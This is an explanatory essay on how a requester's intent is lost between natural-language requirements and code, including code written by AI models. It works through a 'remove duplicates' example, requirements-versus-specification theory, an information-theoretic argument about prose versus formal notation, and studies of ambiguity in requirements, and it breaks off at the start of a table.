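# How intent is lost between requirements and code: natural language, machine-readable interfaces and AI-written software

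## From what someone wants to what a program does

Someone who wants a program describes it in words, and somebody else writes the program from that description. The program may not do what the first person had in mind. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out what a program is for and writing it down, became its own research field in the 1990s because of such failures. Today an AI model often turns the description into code.

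A very short request is enough to show the problem: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, works through it for the list [1,2,3,2,4]. One person may want a single copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4]. Another may want every number that occurs more than once gone altogether, which gives [1,3,4]. In Python either reading takes one line:

```python
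list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))                     # [1, 2, 3, 4]
[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]    # [1, 3, 4]
```

Both lines run, return a list of integers without repeats, and look at a glance like code that removes duplicates. They also return the same result when the input has no repeats, so a test that used only such inputs would not distinguish them. Most programmers would probably guess the first reading, and Lahiri gives the first line as the typical output of an AI model. Someone who wanted the second reading would therefore typically get the wrong code.

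### The chain from intent to code

Suppose a shop runs a prize draw and disqualifies anyone who enters twice. The organiser has a list of customer numbers and wants a program to remove the double entrants. Her *intent* is everything she would accept or reject in the finished program, including preferences she has not yet stated or even noticed. Her intent reaches the program in steps.

| Step | Who stands there | In the prize draw |
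|---|---|---|
| Intent | Customer | Anyone who entered twice is out of the draw |
| Stated requirement | Customer, talking to an analyst | "We need the duplicates out of that list" |
| Written document | Analyst | "Given a list of integers, remove duplicates" |
| Interpretation | Developer and, separately, tester | Keep one copy of each number |
| Code | Developer | `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` |

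An AI model can take the place of the analyst, the developer or the tester. The tester matters more than her position in the table suggests, because she too has to interpret the document the developer works from. If she interprets it the same way as the developer, her tests pass and people who entered twice stay in the draw.

The early steps get the least help from tools. *Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 2004) draws the life of a project as a line from the client's ideas through requirements and design to code, haphazard at the start and more systematic towards the end. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but no comparable tool checks the analyst's document against what the organiser has in mind. In "vibe coding", where a person describes a program to an AI model and accepts the code with little or no review, there may be no analyst or document. *Specification Engineering*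 (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports that a working group at a September 2025 seminar took the specification in such a project to be the whole history of prompts and feedback up to the point where the user accepts the result.

The table also makes the intent look more finished than it usually is. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) notes that a user who sees an early prototype usually thinks of many new things she would like it to do, and that most people did not know they needed a camera in their phone until they saw one. Part of the intent forms only after some of the code exists, so the chain has to be repeated.

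### Four ways to lose part of it

*Specification loss* is a label for the part of the intent that does not reach the program. It has no standard unit. Intent can be lost in at least four ways, and all of them can occur in the prize draw.

The organiser may leave out a requirement because it seems too obvious to mention. Suppose she wants the remaining numbers in order of entry, because early entrants get the better prizes. A developer who collects the numbers in a Python set, which does not preserve order, would meet every written requirement, but the prizes could go to the wrong entrants.

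She may state it ambiguously, as with "remove duplicates", where one text supports two readings that call for different programs.

A reader may misread a clear text. If the analyst had written "remove every number that occurs more than once, including its first occurrence", a developer who has written ordinary de-duplication many times could still skim the sentence and write the ordinary version. It can be hard to tell misreading from ambiguity, because the difference depends on which readings one thinks the text fairly supports, and customers and developers tend to disagree about that afterwards.

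Or the text may go out of date. Next year the shop gives every customer one entry per purchase, so a repeated number is a legitimate second ticket. The document still contains last year's rule, and the code implements it.

These problems are worth distinguishing because different checks find them. An ambiguous sentence may come to light when several readers interpret it differently, and a misreading shows up when somebody compares the code with the text. But studying the document won't reveal a wish that is missing from it, or a rule that was right when the analyst wrote it down but no longer is. Somebody has to go back to the organiser and her shop to find those. Requirements normally change. University of Waterloo's *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* reports that Michael Jackson, one of the founders of the field, told a 1994 conference that two things are known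 about requirements, that they will change and that they will be misunderstood. The same lecture notes explain the change with an idea that goes back to the software researcher Meir Lehman. Once people install and use a program, it becomes part of the situation it was meant to improve, and so alters its own requirements.

### Requirement and specification

Even careful wording leaves a further gap, between a requirement and a specification, which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). A *requirement* is a statement of what should be true in the world once the software is in use. A *specification* is a description of what the program must do, and an implementation can be judged against it. For Zave and Jackson, the requirement belongs entirely to the world outside the computer; in Zave's summary of the paper, the environment "is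 not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The organiser's requirement, for example, concerns people and prizes, while her program handles only numbers.

Facts about that environment connect the two. Write R for the requirement, S for the specification and E for the facts that hold whatever the program does. The specification is good enough if

E, S ⊢ R

that is, if the requirement follows logically from the specification together with the facts. R and S are both wishes, and E has to be true already.

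*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) does this in full for a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. Coins and entries need not alternate, since a teacher may pay for a whole class and then send the children in. The turnstile signals the computer when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it accepts signals to lock and unlock. No program can implement the zoo's requirement directly, because the computer gets no signal when somebody has entered and cannot make anybody insert a coin.

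So Jackson and Zave turn to facts about the turnstile. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, and therefore entries can never outnumber pushes. Also, provided that the program sends its unlock and lock signals in alternation, nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Now there is something for the program to do. If it locks the barrier in time whenever pushes have caught up with coins, then

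entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the zoo has what it wanted. "In time" comes out of the machinery as well. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows it, and at least 10 more before the next push, which gives the program up to 760 milliseconds to lock. Jackson and Zave actually prefer a program that uses some of this allowance, since another coin may arrive in the meantime and make the locking unnecessary.

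Suppose the damping wears out and visitors can now push 400 milliseconds apart. A program that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but the second visitor gets in without paying. Testing the program against the specification would find no error, because the statement that is no longer true is about the hydraulics.

An assumption can also be false because of a part of the world that nobody thought relevant. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens when the driver presses the accelerator to drive away. But air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release when nobody intends to drive away. An analyst who considered only handbrakes would have had no reason to look at the air conditioner.

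A wrong assumption about what sensor readings mean may have contributed to a fatal plane accident. Aircraft must not engage reverse thrust in the air, so the requirement is that it be available only when the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense that, so in Easterbrook's simplified version the specification uses pulses from the wheels, on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw, the flight computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook mentions several factors in the accident, and van Lamsweerde writes only that it "might have resulted" from the wrong assumption.

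Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the program meets the specification, and whether the specification and the stated facts together yield the requirement. Easterbrook thinks software could in principle do both checks, given precise enough descriptions. Validation means checking whether the requirements are the right ones and the facts are true, which he regards as a matter of judgement on which people may reasonably disagree. It is still needed after a proof that E, S ⊢ R, because the proof assumes that E is true.

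Not everybody separates requirements from specifications as Zave and Jackson do. Easterbrook notes that a widely used standard, IEEE 830-1998, makes no distinction between them, and that many authors treat the requirements as whatever the specification contains. Chechik and colleagues report that the specialists at the 2025 seminar did not even agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, while others would have counted nearly any software artifact, including the code, so the participants settled for discussing the properties a specification can have. The distinction is still worth keeping, because without it there is no good way to describe what goes wrong at the turnstile.

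### Notations, from prose to logic

People can write a specification in anything from ordinary sentences to mathematical logic. The more formal the specification, the more software can check, but the room for misunderstanding does not shrink steadily, as the example of "remove duplicates" shows.

Free prose is at one end, followed by templates, which fix the structure of a sentence but not its wording. EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax) has the pattern "When [something happens], the [system] shall [respond]". The organiser's request fits this pattern: "When the user submits a list of integers, the program shall remove duplicates." This makes it a well-formed requirement but removes none of its ambiguity.

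Software can parse and enforce a machine-readable interface, such as a type signature or a JSON Schema (a format for describing the structure of data). The interface can require that both input and output be lists of integers, and JSON Schema can also require the items in a list to be unique, but [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4] both meet these requirements.

A test gives one input and its expected output, such as [1,2,3,2,4] and [1,3,4]. This test distinguishes the two readings, which the schema could not do, but it doesn't specify the output for any other list. After tests, Lahiri's range continues with contracts, which are conditions that the computer checks each time the program runs. Two short contracts resolve the ambiguity in the prize draw. The range then moves to logical specifications in languages such as Dafny, which a separate tool can use to prove that the program behaves correctly on every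 possible input. It ends with small special-purpose languages, in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it.

Real projects mix several of these notations, and somebody has to translate between them. *UOOR* (2025) proposes keeping requirements and code in a single notation because such translation is prone to error. It also concedes that nobody has to learn prose, which makes it hard to replace.

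### How common prose is

Practitioners seem to write requirements mostly in prose, though the evidence is patchy. *Characterizing Requirements Smells* (2024) cites a survey by Kassab and colleagues in which 61% of respondents preferred natural language for requirements and 33% preferred semi-formal notations such as UML, a family of standard software diagrams. These figures show what respondents preferred, which may differ from what they use.

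*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) surveyed practitioners on how they documented requirements in projects with a machine-learning component. About 37% named notebooks, 36% user stories (short sentences of the form "As a customer, I want …"), 30% requirements lists, 22% use case models and 20% data models. Respondents could give more than one answer. Several of these formats have some structure, but their content is still largely ordinary language. About 17% reported that nobody documented the requirements. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), a smaller survey of people who build AI systems, found that 18 participants worked with use cases, 16 with user stories and six with a goal-modelling notation, while three went straight to implementation.

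Even templates have not spread far. Of the 17 researchers and engineers surveyed for *HM-Req* (2026), all but one knew user stories and use cases, but only two knew EARS. That sample is tiny, but two larger surveys by Palomares and colleagues, described in *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), also found low adoption of reusable requirement patterns. They had 50 respondents in 2014 and 71 in 2017. The respondents thought that patterns could improve their requirements, but they lacked a well-defined method for using them.

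Some developers write almost nothing down. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024), one developer of scientific software had given up documentation entirely for lack of time, and another kept requirements as to-do lists in code comments.

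## How much of an intention a description can carry

A reader of "remove duplicates" has to guess something that the organiser knows. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can show how much a cleverer reader would help, because it measures separately what a message conveys and what it leaves open. In *Position*, a paper written for the large machine-learning conference ICML, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) apply the theory to requests for software, images and music. They argue that natural language should not fully replace programming languages and other formal languages, and present a theorem about when a formal description must be at least as short as one in prose.

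### Counting in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and each doubling of the possibilities adds another bit, so n equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ n bits. Entropy is lower when some possibilities are more likely than others, because the answer is easier to guess. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) applies this to debugging, where 5 bits are enough in principle to identify the faulty line among 32 equally suspect ones.

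*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

I(Y; U) = H(Y) − H(Y | U)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | U) is the entropy that remains for somebody who knows U.

Wagner and colleagues model a request as a chain:

Y → T → U → Ŷ

Y is the output the user envisions, such as a particular program. T is the task, which determines the set of all outputs that would satisfy her. U is the description she writes, and Ŷ is what a developer or an AI model produces from it. The organiser's intent corresponds to T rather than to Y. The arrows mean that each step depends on the earlier ones only through the step just before it, so the developer has access to the organiser's intent only through her description.

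The *data processing inequality* holds for every chain of this kind:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

So the finished program cannot contain more information about what she envisioned than her description did. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that U and Ŷ together give about Y:

I(Y; U) + I(Y; Ŷ | U) = I(Y; Ŷ) + I(Y; U | Ŷ)

Once U is known, Ŷ adds no information about Y, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Y; Ŷ) is at most I(Y; U).

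Suppose the organiser has decided three things: whether a customer who entered twice keeps one entry or is out of the draw, whether the remaining numbers stay in order of entry or are sorted, and whether the program prints the numbers it removed. There are eight possible programs, so a developer who considers them equally likely starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. The organiser writes, "Remove duplicates, keep the order, and print what you removed." This settles the order and the printing, but not whether a customer who entered twice keeps one entry. Two programs remain possible, so the sentence carries 2 of the 3 bits the developer needs.

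The developer has to pick one of the two, and he is right half the time. His program settles all three matters, but nothing in the code shows that two of the decisions came from her and the third was a guess. If he instead asks her, "Does somebody who entered twice keep one entry?", her yes or no supplies the missing bit.

The inequality implies that the developer can't get more information about what the organiser wants by studying her sentence for another week, or by having an AI model expand it into ten pages of requirements. The ten pages would probably cover double entrants, but the model would have had to guess what to write about them. They help only if the organiser reads them and objects, and then the information comes from her. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) meets the same limit in translating a user's description into a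 formal specification. Comparing the specification with the description is unlikely to reveal where the specification departs from the user's intent, because anything the description mentioned should already be in the specification.

An experienced developer or a good model can still do better than a coin toss. If nine out of ten people who ask for this want one copy kept, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits instead of 1, and someone who always assumes they want one copy is right 90% of the time. This knowledge is part of the starting probabilities and gives no information about this particular organiser. She is one of the other 10%, so a model with a better estimate of the odds would get her program wrong more consistently.

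The chain no longer describes the situation if the developer also uses what he knows about her shop. If he has read the rules of last year's draw, for example, his program depends on those rules as well as on her sentence. The inequality then applies to the sentence and the rules taken together.

### Details that do not matter and details left to the reader

A description can leave out details that don't matter to the person making the request. If the organiser does not care whether the numbers come out sorted, two of the eight programs would satisfy her, and 2 bits are enough, provided they are the right 2 bits. Wagner and colleagues call this quantity the *task specificity*, σ. They define it as the least mutual information I(Y; Ŷ) at which the output is acceptable with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated risk of failure. When all outputs are equally likely, σ is the logarithm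 of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number of acceptable ones, here log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits. It ranges from 0, where any output will do, to H(Y), where only the exact output she envisioned will do. A request for a poem is close to the low end, and a request to reproduce a particular image is at the high end.

To explain how people get away with saying so little, they arrange descriptions on a "ladder of specification" with four levels:

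- *Overspecification* gives more than is strictly necessary, as in "a cat, not a dog". The repetition protects against misunderstanding.
- *Full specification* states every relevant detail, as code or an exact colour value does.
- *Pragmatic underspecification* leaves out things the speaker does have preferences about, in the expectation that the listener will infer them.
- *Indifferent underspecification* leaves out things she has no preference about. Their example is "use any reasonable color scheme".

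Specification loss depends on the difference between the last two cases. If the listener fills in a detail differently from how the speaker would have, that is a failure in the pragmatic case but not in the indifferent one.

Pragmatic underspecification covers different situations. A client who asks for "professional styling" may have a definite look in mind and rely on shared conventions to convey it. She may have preferences that she discovers only when she sees a result. Or she may delegate, like a manager who says "handle the deployment" and adopts whatever the engineer judges best, within reason.

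The wording of a request often doesn't show which situation applies. "Remove duplicates" doesn't specify the order of the numbers or whether the program should use a Python set or a dictionary. The organiser cares a lot about the order, because of the prizes, and has never heard of dictionaries. Undiscovered preferences are even harder to identify, because she would sincerely say that she didn't mind. The formal part of the paper treats the unstated constraints as a fixed set that the user already intends, which suits the client with a definite look in mind better than the one who is about to find out what she wants.

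### The crossover theorem

Wagner and colleagues then compare the length of each kind of description, again in bits, and assume that shorter is more efficient.

On the formal route the user writes the output directly, say as code. Describing it takes H(Y) bits on average at the very least. Real notations take more, because they contain keywords, boilerplate and declarations that a reader could have predicted. The excess is the *redundancy*, R_formal:

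L_formal = H(Y) + R_formal

Prose has to convey only the σ bits that the task requires, but it adds an overhead. An efficient language has short expressions for frequent messages, which in everyday language are the things people often talk about. A code made for the purpose needs 3 bits to name one of the eight programs above. A general-purpose language also has to cover subjects such as the weather and football, so it might in effect give each program a probability of 1 in 32 and use 5 bits to name it. The 2 extra bits are the *translation gap*, Δ_trans. In general, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(p_M ‖ p_NL), the average number of extra bits needed to describe things that occur with probabilities p_M in a language suited to the probabilities p_NL. The paper's own example of a mismatch between the two sets of probabilities is the colour of bananas. Bananas in pictures are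 mostly yellow, but people rarely say "yellow banana" because the adjective seems redundant.

The length of a prose description is therefore

L_NL ≥ σ + Δ_trans

Prose can be the shorter of the two only if σ + Δ_trans < H(Y) + R_formal. Solving for σ gives the crossover threshold:

σ* = H(Y) + R_formal − Δ_trans

With invented figures of H(Y) = 1,000 bits, R_formal = 100 bits and Δ_trans = 400 bits, the threshold is 700 bits. The formal description takes 1,100 bits for every task.

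| Task specificity σ | Prose takes | Formal description takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 bits | at least 700 bits | 1,100 bits | Prose can be shorter |
| 700 bits | at least 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits | Prose can at best be equally short |
| 900 bits | at least 1,300 bits | 1,100 bits | Formal is shorter |

Below the threshold, prose can be shorter than code but doesn't have to be. The 700 bits in the top row are a minimum, and real English is redundant. A rambling request for the 300-bit task might take 1,500 bits, and then the user would have done better to write the code.

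A task can exceed the threshold only if the formal language is compact enough, that is, if R_formal is smaller than Δ_trans. If the redundancy in the example rises from 100 to 500 bits, σ* becomes 1,100, which no task can reach because none requires more than the 1,000 bits in H(Y). Prose could then be shorter even when every detail matters. Wagner and colleagues expect specialised languages to be compact enough for their subjects, but they offer this as an intuition and also cite research suggesting that some formal languages are more redundant than English. They measure neither R_formal nor Δ_trans for code, so whether ordinary programming has such a threshold, and where it lies, is an open question.

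They give the example of a colour image of 250 by 250 pixels, which can take 2^1,500,000 forms. Singling one out would take 300,000 characters from a 32-character alphabet, at 5 bits each, which is about the length of a novel. They acknowledge that most of these images would look like static and that people want only a small fraction of them.

Wagner and colleagues' most direct evidence from actual use also concerns images. It comes from a 2023 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues of successive prompts to the image generator Midjourney. Users' prompts grew longer and more complex as the exchange went on, as one would expect if their demands were becoming more specific. The prompts also drifted towards phrases that happened to work, such as "4k" and "artstation", which Wagner and colleagues interpret as users reducing the translation gap. I(Y; Ŷ) may well have risen in these exchanges, but nobody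 compared the prompts with a formal alternative, so the study does not locate a crossover. If users can shrink the gap by picking up jargon, the threshold also rises as they do so. Wagner and colleagues maintain that some gap will persist however capable the models become. That may be true, but the argument needs a gap larger than R_formal, not just one above zero.

### Where the theorem is weak

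The theorem compares lengths, but people who commission software mostly worry about errors, and the two are only loosely related. If a description leaves two equally likely readings, 1 bit is missing and the best guess is right half the time. If it leaves one reading with a probability of 80% and three that share the other 20% equally, slightly more than 1 bit is missing, yet the best guess is right 80% of the time. Bits also don't measure importance, since the bit that decides whether double entrants stay in the draw counts the same as the bit that decides whether the program prints a list.

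The model also makes the formal route look safer than it is. The route runs straight from Y to Ŷ, which leaves out any mistakes a person might make in writing the program. The organiser cannot program at all. Wagner and colleagues accept that learning and using a formal language takes extra effort, which may raise the threshold but, they think, should not eliminate it. They don't explain how to measure that effort in bits.

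A more basic difficulty is the assumption that a formal description always fixes the whole output. Code does, more or less. (Less, if one believes *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-assisted programming, which points out that programmers routinely build on libraries they know only from a short README and a few function signatures.) A postcondition, however, is formal and can be partial. This one, in Python, expresses the organiser's rule:

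```python
sorted(result) == sorted(x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

A formal description can have an exact meaning and still accept the right numbers in any order. A footnote in the paper allows a formal expression to denote a set of objects, but the paper's formula for description length does not use this. If it did, a formal description that states only what matters would take about σ + R′ bits, where R′ is the overhead of the specification language, while prose takes at least σ + Δ_trans. Because σ appears in both, which description is shorter would depend on the overheads R′ and Δ_trans, and the formal one might be shorter even for a very loose task.

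A formal specification may also be longer than the program it describes. The postcondition above is longer than the one-line program that satisfies it. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a comprehensive formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

There is also a problem on the prose side of the formula. Wagner and colleagues define Δ_trans as the extra cost of describing the entire output, and then add all of it even when the user describes only a part. Their proof does not justify this step. Divide the output into a part A that the description covers and a remainder B that it leaves open. The divergence divides in the same way:

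Δ_trans = (gap for A) + (average gap for B, given A)

Somebody who describes only A should face only the gap for A. How much this shrinks the gap depends on where the gap comes from. In the example with the eight programs, both extra bits establish that the conversation is about these programs and not the weather, so she needs them however little she says next. But prose may need extra bits mainly for fine detail, like the exact position of a button on a screen, in which case a user who leaves the detail open avoids most of the gap.

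A weaker form of the theorem still holds despite this. If the overhead grows in proportion to σ, prose takes at least 1.4σ bits in the numerical example, and the threshold rises from 700 to about 786. A threshold still exists because a task that fixes the whole output has the full gap, and 1,400 bits is more than 1,100. But one can't take the formula for σ* literally and use it to calculate where prose stops being worthwhile.

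### Dijkstra's objection

The best-known case against programming in ordinary language is much older and has little to do with length. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made it in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978). Some people hoped that machines that understood English would make life easier by taking over part of the programmer's work. Dijkstra replied that the amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can leave both sides with more to do. This was why engineers had come to prefer what he called "narrow interfaces".

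He supported this with a short history of mathematics. In his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and algebra in the Islamic world died when it returned to a rhetorical style. Progress came with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole, which let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He valued formal texts because they can be manipulated by a few simple rules, which exclude all sorts of nonsense. He thought the "naturalness" of our native tongues comes down to the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

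This addresses the errors a notation lets through, which the crossover theorem leaves out. But it has a limit. In the prize draw, the rules of Python allow both lines for removing duplicates, even though one of them is wrong for the organiser.

Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) applies Dijkstra's argument to coding agents. Her example is Symphony, OpenAI's program for managing coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for Symphony and invites users to have an agent build the program from it in any language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code, including lists of database fields, a formula for the delay between retries, and stretches of pseudocode. It was a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. When she had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even after she got rid of the error messages,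 it ran without making progress on a request to create an empty repository. One attempt in a less common language is weak evidence, and it cannot show whether the specification left something out or the agent misread it. Still, the specification was much shorter than the code and did not do the same job, which comparing their lengths alone would not have shown.

Gonzalez claims more in her title than her example supports. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, replies to that title in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. He argues that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs and code is one member of that set, so the two are distinct whenever the set has more than one member. For example, a manager might ask for a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres, without deciding whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. If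 she would be happy with any reasonable result, her specification is sufficient, however incomplete it looks to a programmer. In *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026), on the blog The Phoenix Architecture, Chad Fowler adds that even executable code can leave the implementation open. The condition `decode(encode(x)) == x` constrains every encoder and decoder without choosing a data format. But Fowler agrees with Gonzalez about the labour involved, because a team that had to restate every decision of the program in another form would have two codebases.

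### Conversation and useful openness

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees with Dijkstra about the power of symbols but argues that programming in English can still work (*On the success of 'natural language programming'*, 2025). He observes that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language, because customers and managers speak it. These specifications are usually fuzzy and incomplete, but they work, partly because developers bring common sense and experience of similar projects, and partly because they ask questions, such as whether a customer who wrote "daily average" wanted the mean or the median. Brooker thinks a specification develops through repeated rounds of questions and revisions. In his view, critics picture a single leap from a messy description to a perfect program and count every further round as a failure.

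Wagner and colleagues state that they assume a single exchange. They mention repeated attempts only as something that makes prose longer and lowers the threshold. Brooker argues that the user can also contribute new information in each round. Her answer adds a new arrow from Y to the chain. The data processing inequality still holds for the conversation as a whole, but the conversation can carry far more information about her intent than her opening sentence did.

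How many rounds would it take? Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, calculate a limit for a method in which the computer chooses an input and the user supplies the output she wants for it. Let p be the probability the method gives to her intended behaviour at the start, at most one half, and let every answer carry at least γ bits. The method then stops after no more than

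⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions. For one of eight equally likely programs and 1 bit per answer, that makes three. Once the organiser's sentence has narrowed the eight to two, one question is enough, as in the worked case. The method stops when a single behaviour has more than half of the probability, and it returns the wrong one only if some behaviour that seemed likelier than hers at the start fits all her answers. People with unusual wishes therefore run the greater risk here too. And the starting probabilities come from a language model, whose poor calibration limited the method's accuracy in Chan and Cotterell's experiments.

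Questions also shift some of the describing to the developer. When he asks whether double entrants keep one entry, he has found the words, and the organiser only has to say no. He has to bridge most of the translation gap, so prose takes her less effort than the theorem suggests, though a task that requires 900 bits would still take 900 perfectly chosen yes/no questions. Shared vocabulary also helps. Brooker notes that once people have agreed what they mean by "average" or "authenticated", they can use the word without explaining it again.

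However, the conversation has to continue until someone notices the error, and Brooker concedes that the current answer may not be obviously wrong. If nobody enters twice this year, the organiser will see a correct list of numbers and accept the program. Lahiri makes the related point that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. For programs where exact answers matter, Brooker expects people to keep returning to symbolic languages such as SQL or TLA+, and he doesn't consider that a failure of natural language.

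Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub Next and the designer of the language F#, questions whether openness is a defect. In *On Natural Language Programming* (2025), he argues against what he calls "Dijkstra's Ghost" and says well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that matter to people. In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), he compares natural language programming to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the machine finds something that meets them. He argues that much of what people call ambiguity is "genuinely useful generality", and that the skill often lies in specifying less.

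Syme's useful generality is close to indifferent underspecification, in which the person asking has no preference among the options left open. The manager who leaves the layout of her converter open gets a program sooner and can still accept a design she would not have thought of. The instruction "remove duplicates" looks just as general, but leaving its two readings open is useful only if the organiser, when asked, would have accepted either.

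Wagner and colleagues recommend combining prose, for the parts of a task that can stay loose, with formal notation for the rest. People who prompt coding models already do something similar. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (2026) examined chat-based coding prompts and found that they almost always contained details of the solution alongside what the user wanted the program to do. These details need not be formal, since naming a library or an algorithm in plain English would count. The organiser could likewise follow a request for a friendly-looking page with the line `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 3, 4]`.

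## When readers take the same sentence differently

"Remove duplicates" can be read two ways because one of its words can mean two things. Other requirements are ambiguous because of their grammar, an unclear pronoun, words like "all", or differences in what their readers know.

### Where a second reading comes from

Grammar often leaves open which words belong together. One requirement in a Dutch data-processing project was for an "overview of old and new values with difference percentages". The percentages could go with the new values alone, or with a comparison of old and new. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) had three professionals read the requirement, and all three chose the comparison, which makes more sense. Even on that reading, it is unclear which value the percentage should be based on. If a value rises from 80 to 100, the difference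 is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one.

A word that refers back to earlier text can have more than one possible referent. *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) gives the example of a library system. When a user requests an available book, the system assigns it to her. When she requests a book that somebody else has borrowed, the system places a hold on it. The next sentence begins "If so" and requires the system to increase the book's request counter. Depending on what "so" refers to, the counter records loans, holds or both.

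Quantifiers and plurals can also make a sentence ambiguous. Ribeiro takes the example "All lights in the room are connected to a single switch" from a handbook by Berry and colleagues. The sentence could mean that one switch controls all the lights or that each light has its own switch. A program that manages the lights would need to store different data in each case.

Readers can interpret a requirement differently even when its wording looks fine. Specialists call this pragmatic ambiguity, because the meaning depends on context, including what the reader already knows. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) gives the example "The system must provide real-time analytics on server performance." A system administrator might expect new figures every minute, and a software engineer every few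 milliseconds. A manager who needs the figures for business decisions might be content with hourly or daily updates.

"Real-time" is also vague, as are "fast" and "user-friendly". Some authors treat vagueness as a separate problem, since a vague word has a blurred boundary rather than two distinct meanings. The difference matters little to a developer, who has to choose a boundary and may choose a different one from the customer's. Vagueness was by far the most common defect in the Dutch project. De Bruijn and a colleague reviewed 102 of its requirements with a checklist and found vagueness in 58.

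### Why readers don't notice

People usually believe that their first understanding of an ambiguous sentence is the only possible one, which Ribeiro calls *subconscious disambiguation*. The reader then has no reason to ask the author what he meant, and if she has understood the sentence differently, neither of them knows.

Reading would be impossible without this habit. De Bruijn and Dekkers ran their requirements through Alpino, a program that analyses Dutch grammar. It found an average of 33 possible structures per requirement, even though they capped the count at 50, and only one requirement had a single structure. Most of the alternatives make no sense or make no difference, and people discard them without effort. The habit does harm only when readers discard a reading the author intended.

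People can miss ambiguities even when they are looking for them. The two people with the checklist found no ambiguity in ten requirements that the panel of three professionals had understood in different ways. De Bruijn and Dekkers later re-examined five of the ten and found that three contained a kind of ambiguity listed on the checklist. Tjong, Hartley and Berry, who drew up rules for finding ambiguous sentences, recommend asking the client about every ambiguity an inspector detects, which is sound advice but doesn't help with ambiguities that nobody detects.

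Ribeiro reasoned that people overlook ambiguities that come from everyday usage, such as the habit of putting "only" in front of the verb whatever it is supposed to modify. She chose five types of this kind and searched three specifications from one company, with 12,054 requirements on 277 pages, for cue words such as "only", "this" and "all". She found about 3,000. In most places the context left one sensible reading, and she also excluded cases where notes in the document showed that the engineers had discussed the point. After repeated review, 18 ambiguities remained. She had time to ask the chief requirements engineers of the three projects about only four of them, and none of the engineers had noticed the ones she showed them.

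### Does "if" mean "only if"?

The requirement "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown" can be read as also forbidding the message when there is no error, or as leaving that case open. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a survey of 104 people who work with requirements in industry.

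The 104 participants each read twelve conditional sentences. Four came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, four came from NASA and ESA documents, and four were copies of the car-door sentences with the events replaced by abstract names such as "event A". In each group, one sentence used "if", one "when", one "while" and one "after". For every sentence, the participants said what happens if the condition does not occur and when the consequence occurs, which gave 1,248 answers to each question.

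Readers were almost evenly divided about what happens when the condition is not met. In 46.9% of the answers, they thought the consequence does not occur either, and in 51% they thought the sentence does not define what happens. In the remaining 2.1%, they chose the option that the consequence occurs anyway, which Fischbach and colleagues had included to catch careless readers.

Logic has a separate formula for each of the two main readings. Write e₁ for "the system detects an error" and e₂ for "the message is shown":

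e₁ ⇒ e₂ (if there is an error, there is a message)

e₁ ⇔ e₂ (there is a message if, and only if, there is an error)

They lead to different tests:

| Test | Required by e₁ ⇒ e₂ | Required by e₁ ⇔ e₂ |
|---|---|---|
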